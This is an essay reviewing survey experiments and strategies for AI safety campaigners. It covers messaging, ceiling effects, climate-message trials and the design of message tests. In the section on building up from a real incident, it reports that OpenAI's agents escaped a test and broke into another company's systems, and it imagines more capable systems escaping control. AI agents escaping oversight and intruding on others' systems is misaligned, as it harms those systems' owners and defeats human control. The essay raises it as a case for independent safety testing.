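If people give AI a low priority because it seems far away, telling them it will arrive sooner should make them want action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. A control group got no date.

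According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts, taken together, increased worry about technological unemployment. But the earlier dates generally didn't increase it more than the latest one. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang thought people might have found that date more credible. This is plausible, but the result doesn't show that 2060 worked better than 2026. With about 600 people in each group, one forecast's effect could be statistically significant and another's fall just short, even if the two effects were almost the same.

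The experiment also leaves open how people would react if catastrophe were forecast to come sooner. Someone who expects to lose their job in two years can start retraining without government help, but nobody can prepare for extinction on their own.

Policy opinions can also change without an increase in fear. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia studied 1,041 working-age British adults and had some of them try generative AI. Those who did felt no more at risk and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy.

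### When most people already agree

A message may also fail to raise support because support is already high, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Suppose a message wins over one in ten of the people who oppose safety rules. If 50% of the public already support the rules, support rises to 55%. If 90% already support them, the same message raises support to only 91%. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise, and about 13,500 in each group for the second.

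In a German survey from June 2023 analysed by Cremaschi and colleagues, 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. Even among those who thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, 73% wanted some legal requirements. In the researchers' statistical model, fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained only 0.4% of the differences in people's answers.

The same fear mattered much more when people judged whether the EU's rules went far enough. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Only 23% of people had already heard of the EU's plans, so many of these answers probably reflect a general feeling about AI rather than a view of the law. Still, asking how strict rules should be can reveal differences between worried and calm people that don't show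 up when they are asked whether there should be rules at all.

Another way around the ceiling is to make people choose between things they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. The researchers then showed them pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to the government or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

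People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This preference is much weaker than answers to a question about regulation alone would suggest. The preferences for government control and for international rules were each only about a quarter as strong. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in China preferred national ones. This matters for the prospects of a treaty because the two countries lead the development of AI.

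People who thought AI risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. Bullock and colleagues found a similar link for tougher measures in their 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. They asked about slowing AI development and bans, including a worldwide ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Average support for each was a little under 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. After adjusting for trust and demographics, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing development and 0.59 more supportive of bans.

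These links are correlations. The measure of perceived risk also combined four statements, about harm to oneself, harm to Americans, harm to future generations, and extinction, and people agreed least with the one about extinction. A person could want a ban on smarter-than-human AI mainly because they expect it to take their children's jobs.

Public support seems to depend more on fear when a policy is more demanding. Safety tests sound sensible to almost anyone, including the many people in 2023 who wanted a federal agency for AI but rarely worried about it. People probably need a stronger reason to support a ban that could deprive them of useful products or slow economic growth.

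### Sixty-three countries and four outcomes

The largest test of whether one message can change beliefs, policy support and action together was about climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 short texts or exercises, or a literary passage as a control. Experts had suggested the 11 because earlier research seemed to support them.

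Everyone then took the same four tests. In the last, which required effort, people could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page they completed.

| Outcome | Most effective approach | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
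| Support for climate policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share climate information online | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1 percentage points |
| Pages completed to plant trees | None | None |

A different approach worked best for each of the first three outcomes, and all three approaches seemed to reduce tree planting. Arousing negative emotions, one of the three, also appeared to lower support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it. A campaigner who judged that approach by how often people shared information would have missed both problems.

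The gains in belief were small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100. Many approaches affected belief most among people who were uncertain, but most did little to increase policy support among people who began with low belief.

The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, five of the 11 increased tree planting, including telling people about the scientific consensus. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Even if time explains the fall, campaigners face a similar constraint because their supporters' time is limited too.

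A later trial gave more encouraging results but used an easier test. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 approaches among 7,624 Americans and reported that some encouraged people to share information and take action without backfiring. However, it measured action by how much more or less people intended to do things such as volunteering or eating vegan meals. Such intentions may not lead to action. In the three-country petition experiment, about 14 people intended to sign for each one who did.

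### Salience and lawmaking

Researchers know much less about whether raising the salience of AI would lead to new laws. Battiston and colleagues examined Facebook posts by party leaders in their three countries since 2020, and the main parties' latest national election programmes. Neither mentioned AI or automation much. They suggest that politicians avoid the subject because most voters hold moderate views and nobody knows who will gain or lose from AI in the long run. Voters may also rank AI low because politicians seldom mention it.

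Laws can pass without much public attention. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI law in 2024, and a year later people in France, Germany and Poland still ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Legislators can also resist pressure from their own leaders on a low-ranking issue. Toscano and Stone describe how Republican leaders in the United States twice failed to attach a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills. President Trump then ordered officials to propose a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome".

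Lundgren and Tallberg found that, of the major powers' approaches to AI, American policy fitted public preferences worst, even when they looked only at Americans' preferences. That policy favoured innovation and left much to companies. We would expect such a gap if voters like Senator Ruiz's have an opinion on AI but don't vote on it. Lobbying could also produce it, as could politicians who sincerely think the voters are wrong.

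Greater salience may explain only part of the regulation that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Such an accident can push an issue up the agenda within days, but this one also changed people's opinion of nuclear power and exposed faults that officials hadn't known about.

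## What the findings mean for people who campaign on AI safety

AI safety campaigners disagree about whom to talk to and what to say first. Some lead with present harms, and others say plainly that AI could kill everyone. A campaigner could also start with a real incident and build up to that danger, or talk to officials instead of the public. Each strategy depends on at least one assumption that nobody has tested well.

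### Leading with present harms

People can want AI regulated without knowing what misalignment is. CFG and its co-authors therefore recommend that campaigners talk about jobs, children and relationships, which people already care about. If enough people complain, politicians face what the paper calls "policy demand". The paper's main example is news of suicides linked to chatbots. A parent horrified by these stories might support compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies. A government with the power to demand tests could later use that power to check for catastrophic risks.

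Several campaigners take a similar view in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. John Sherman, who runs the nonprofit GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape them. People who don't focus on extinction use the approach too. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies, calls for AI to become an issue about people's "material lives".

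Campaigning on AI's present harms to reduce the risk of extinction assumes that worry about one harm leads to laws that also reduce another. There is good evidence that messages about present harms appeal to people more than messages about extinction, but much less that the resulting worry carries over to other risks. Bad news about AI's energy use did lower people's opinion of AI in general. But a politician's warning about jobs raised support not only for regulation but also for redistribution and education, which would do nothing about misalignment.

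| Worry | A law that would address it directly | Likely effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job to AI | Money for retraining | None |
| Children's use of chatbots | Age limits and parental controls | Almost none |
| Data centres' use of water and power | A local ban on new data centres | Small, if companies can build elsewhere |
| Chatbots that give dangerous advice | Compulsory tests before release | Useful only if the tests also look for loss of control |

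Even the last law might not help much, because a test of whether a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice won't show whether an AI agent would hack its way out of a laboratory. The government could use the same legal power to demand a test for that, but somebody would still have to write the test and persuade the government to require it.

CFG and its co-authors accept that a campaign could end in age restrictions or symbolic bans, which might calm the public without making governments better at controlling AI. They say campaigners must deliberately connect each harm to broader rules.

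Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), doubts that campaigners could keep control of a movement's demands. People who join because of their jobs or electricity bills will want laws about those issues. The most useful safety policies also keep changing with the technology, and movements find it hard to change their demands. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4 would now have an obsolete aim. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

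McCoy argues that safety campaigners will always have less money and influence than the AI industry unless they join forces with larger groups. That may be true, but some allies will be more useful than others. Campaigners would do best to choose harms whose obvious remedy is a law they already want, which makes dangerous chatbots a much better subject than data centres.

### Saying plainly that AI could kill everyone

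Soares thinks campaigners should say what they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, he argues that if a speaker sounds ashamed of worrying about extinction, listeners will treat the worry as shameful. He describes a dinner at which other guests cautiously told an elected official that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

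Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he thinks people can do politely. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of calling the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky". He disapproves when someone who fears superintelligence says only that terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped draft the bill, thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry, which he found understandable because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual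 reports. He admits that both of them could fit the veto into what they already believed, which makes it weak evidence for choosing between their views.

His main evidence is the praise his book received before publication. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. However, few of the famous people they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had endorsed it publicly. These responses show that some influential people will take a blunt warning seriously, but they are weak evidence of how the average voter would react, since that voter will probably never open the book.

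At Harvard, the people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most. But Kestin and Soares also found that prior familiarity did not predict people's estimates before the talk, so even the newcomers had apparently arrived thinking a catastrophe quite likely. YouGov found almost the same level of concern about AI ending humanity in June 2025 and spring 2026, before and after the book came out, so the book had no visible effect on the public as a whole.

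This strategy assumes that people who would never attend such a talk will respond like those who do. Some groups are now trying to reach people who wouldn't attend. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to talk about rogue AI. Because their followers came for other topics, those followers' reactions would be better evidence than the Harvard audience's.

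Sounding certain can also annoy people. One commenter on the essay argued that if a speaker treats a disputed claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the other person believes. A campaigner could state their own belief and acknowledge the listener's likely doubt by saying "I think this could kill us, and I know that sounds strange."

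### Building up from a real incident

A single message could start with a familiar harm and still reach extinction. Suppose a campaigner has one minute with Denise, and makes four points:

1. Companies release chatbots that children use before anyone independent has tested them.
2. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first.
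3. A far more capable system might escape in the same way, and people might be unable to stop it before it killed them.
4. Congress could require independent tests before companies release such systems.

There is some evidence for each part. People respond well to messages about children, and the incident seemed to make catastrophe plausible to both liberals and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. Frightening messages also tend to work better when they describe a response that would help. But this evidence doesn't show that the parts work together. The focus groups came closest to testing the combination, but they weren't a controlled experiment.

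The main assumption is that Denise will accept the step from the second point to the third. She might instead conclude that the system works because the companies found the problem and fixed it. The campaigner would then need to explain why greater capability could make the next escape harder to detect or reverse. Greg, who distrusts regulators, may accept independent tests but start to doubt the danger if the last point calls for a worldwide ban.

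Soares might object to starting with children when the speaker's real concern is extinction. But his standard is whether the speaker has "straightforwardly named the key issue", and this message meets it as long as the campaigner still makes the third point when Denise looks sceptical.

This seems the most promising way to address the general public, because Denise can check the incident and learn from the message what she could support. But campaigners can't decide when incidents happen, and people forget them.

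### Persuading officials and experts

Leicht thinks AI safety already has its two most useful assets, the respect of experts and a public that broadly favours regulation, and he fears that a mass movement would damage both. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht believes they did partly because opposition to the ban looked genuine. If funders had paid to organise that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. He prefers small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists, alongside expert advocacy.

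Insiders have had some success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) cites as examples President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI law. But President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. An official who understands the danger can lose an election or change jobs. Senator Ruiz might read every briefing and still side with the 30 people who would otherwise abandon her.

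Detail probably matters more to officials than to the public, because someone who writes a testing law has to know what the tests should measure. But some officials may not want it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which discusses how to present structured arguments that an AI system is safe, says that senior government decision-makers often lack the necessary technical skills and that communication should allow for this. A campaigner might give a minister a one-page document and give the minister's staff a forty-page version.

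Experts can also mislead officials by being too cautious. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist, and says AI researchers should feel able to state their views honestly. If they don't, an official who consults ten of them may hear ten estimates, each lower than what the researcher privately believes.

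This strategy assumes that officials will act without much pressure from voters and that their successors won't undo the results. The record gives some support to the first assumption but little to the second. Nobody knows which of these policies would exist without the insiders. Segerie's claim that policymakers haven't heard the case is also an estimate.

Insiders and popular campaigns can work together. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the campaign against slavery in Britain, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. That campaign founded its committee in 1787 and won a law banning the slave trade 20 years later, which is much longer than AI campaigners would have if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

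### Informing people without misleading them

If Denise ends up with a more accurate view but is less worried, someone who wants to inform her should be glad, while someone who only wants to persuade her would count that as a failure. Soares's standard is closer to informing, because he asks whether speakers have described the situation as they see it, rather than whether they have caused as much concern as possible. For example, the expert estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts poll may have lowered some people's own estimates, but an honest campaigner who relies on expert opinion shouldn't hide it for that reason.

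Vivid stories cause a similar problem. CFG and its co-authors recommend stories about present harms "regardless of how common they may be", but acknowledge that these stories can make people think the harms are more common than they are. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one teenage user in 500,000. Denise reads about one of these teenagers and guesses that the chatbot seriously harms one in 500. The story is true, but her estimate is 1,000 times too high. A campaigner telling this story could prevent the mistake by adding the real figure, or by saying that nobody knows it. A rare harm may still justify a law, particularly if the fix is cheap.

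True numbers can mislead too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* advises saying that a risk has a 10% chance of happening rather than a 90% chance of not happening, because the second wording may make it seem less likely. If the wording changes how people feel about the same risk, the fairest solution is to give both numbers, which adds only a few words.

Although the AI Impacts arguments seemed to do better without objections, leaving objections out would be unfair to listeners, and probably unwise, since they will hear them elsewhere. A campaigner who can't answer a serious objection should become less certain, and say so.

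Failed predictions could cost campaigners a great deal of trust. Suppose Rosa is 80% sure that a campaign group is careful and thinks it is otherwise alarmist. The group says there is a 90% chance of a major AI disaster by 2028. Rosa thinks such a prediction would come true 90% of the time if the group is careful and 10% of the time if it is alarmist. If 2028 passes without a disaster, Bayes's rule gives:

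odds that the group is careful = 4 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.44

Rosa's trust falls from 80% to about 31%. If the group had instead given the disaster a 20% chance, and she thought such predictions from an alarmist group come true 5% of the time, the odds would be 4 × (0.8 ÷ 0.95), or about 3.4, and her trust would fall only to 77%. The group shouldn't say 20% if it believes 90%, but it should be very sure before it names a date.

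Campaigners also have some responsibility for what frightened people do. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about extinction risk from AI. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because campaigners raised the alarm before giving people a political outlet. The article notes that decades of warnings about climate change haven't caused the violence one might expect. One attack can't show whether warnings lead to violence, but campaigners can easily condemn violence and give people something lawful to do.

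### Andrew Ng's objection

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, thinks much of this campaigning harms the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. His example is a large British study in which the extinction message largely failed, while messages about environmental damage and AI in warfare did better.

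Ng compares such messages to the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged for years. He says the resulting lack of nuclear power led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. He thinks the public already believes data centres harm the environment much more than they do. He also accuses large AI companies of exaggerating danger to block free, open-source competitors. Ng supports limits on harmful uses of AI, but fears that one badly designed state law could hold back AI development everywhere.

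Ng appears to be describing the Social Change Lab study. The study's funding proposal, on the website Manifund, partly supports his description. The group wanted to find messages that would make people more willing to act and that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. But it started from polls in which most people were already concerned, and hoped to turn their concern into participation. Public health officials also test their messages, and choosing the clearest or most moving way to say something true isn't propaganda.

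Ng's comparison of AI with nuclear power assumes that people are overestimating the danger of AI. If they are, alarming them could do great harm by delaying useful technology. But if the danger is as large as Soares thinks, failing to alarm them would be much worse. The comparison is a good reason to check whether a warning is accurate, but it can't show that the warning is wrong.

Ng's objection is strongest against a campaigner who fears extinction but talks about data centres' water use because it polls well, without caring whether the claims are true. Soares would probably agree, because he thinks people can tell when someone is hiding their real concern and become suspicious. Campaigners who lead with present harms can answer both men if they believe what they say about those harms and don't hide their concern about extinction.

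### Testing a message before using it

A group that wants to test its message about the OpenAI incident should first decide which results would make it abandon the message, then publish its plan before collecting any data. Ideally someone with no stake in the result would run the test. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026) proposes a neutral organisation to do this kind of work, modelled on the British charity Climate Outreach, which turns research on audiences into free advice.

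The researcher asks American adults how concerned they are about several dangers, including some unrelated to AI so that the study's purpose isn't obvious. A week later, those who return each read two short texts chosen at random.

| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither message | Coastal erosion | Gardening |
| Warning only | The AI warning | Gardening |
| Opposing message only | Coastal erosion | The case against the warning |
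| Both messages | The AI warning | The case against the warning |

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the warning on its own, and comparing the last two shows its effect once people have heard the other side. Someone who believes the opposing case should write it, because campaigners tend to write weak versions of their opponents' arguments. The test should also include several versions of the warning.

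Everyone then answers questions about how likely a catastrophe is, how concerned they are about losing control of AI, and which problems matter most to them. They also choose between laws, such as age limits, retraining and independent safety tests, which would show whether worried people support the laws that campaigners want. Asking them how often they think incidents like OpenAI's happen would help show whether the warning misleads people. Finally, everyone gets a link to a real petition for independent tests, and the researcher records who signs.

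A British randomised trial shows why measuring one outcome isn't enough. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, people who read an article were more likely to name the environment as a top problem and to support environmental policies. But they were less likely to call themselves environmentalists, and their concern about climate change didn't measurably change.

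After a month, the researcher asks about concern again, in what looks like an unrelated survey. The number of people needed in each group at that point is roughly:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between a person's answers at the start and at the end. The constant 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. Asking about concern at the start helps because people's initial answers account for much of the variation between them that is unrelated to the message.

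If the warning raises concern by 0.15 standard deviations and two-thirds of this remains after a month, as in Alexander's study, the remaining effect is 0.1 standard deviations. If r is 0.7, the researcher needs 15.7 × 0.51 ÷ 0.01, or about 800 people per group. If a third of people drop out during the month, each group must start with about 1,200.

Testing the effect on petition signing requires a larger sample. If 3% of people would sign without the warning, detecting a rise to 5% takes about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in total, which would also leave enough people for the follow-up. At the price Wilson paid for his pilot study, the three surveys would cost about $25,000, or more if the texts took longer than three minutes to read. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted for about 1,600 people across eight conditions, or at most 200 per condition. Without adjusting for earlier answers,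 a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. Social Change Lab's eventual study was larger.

Measuring precisely how much the opposing message weakens the warning would take at least 12,000 people, twice the 6,000 mentioned above. But if the warning works on its own and has no detectable effect on people who also read the opposing message, the campaigners should find out which objection people found convincing and whether it is right.

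If a message works on paid participants, campaigners should then test it on people who aren't paid to read it. Researchers did this for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, in a randomised trial of its messages that reached over 350,000 Facebook users, according to LSE. An AI safety group could randomly assign different messages to towns and count how many people in each town contact their representatives.
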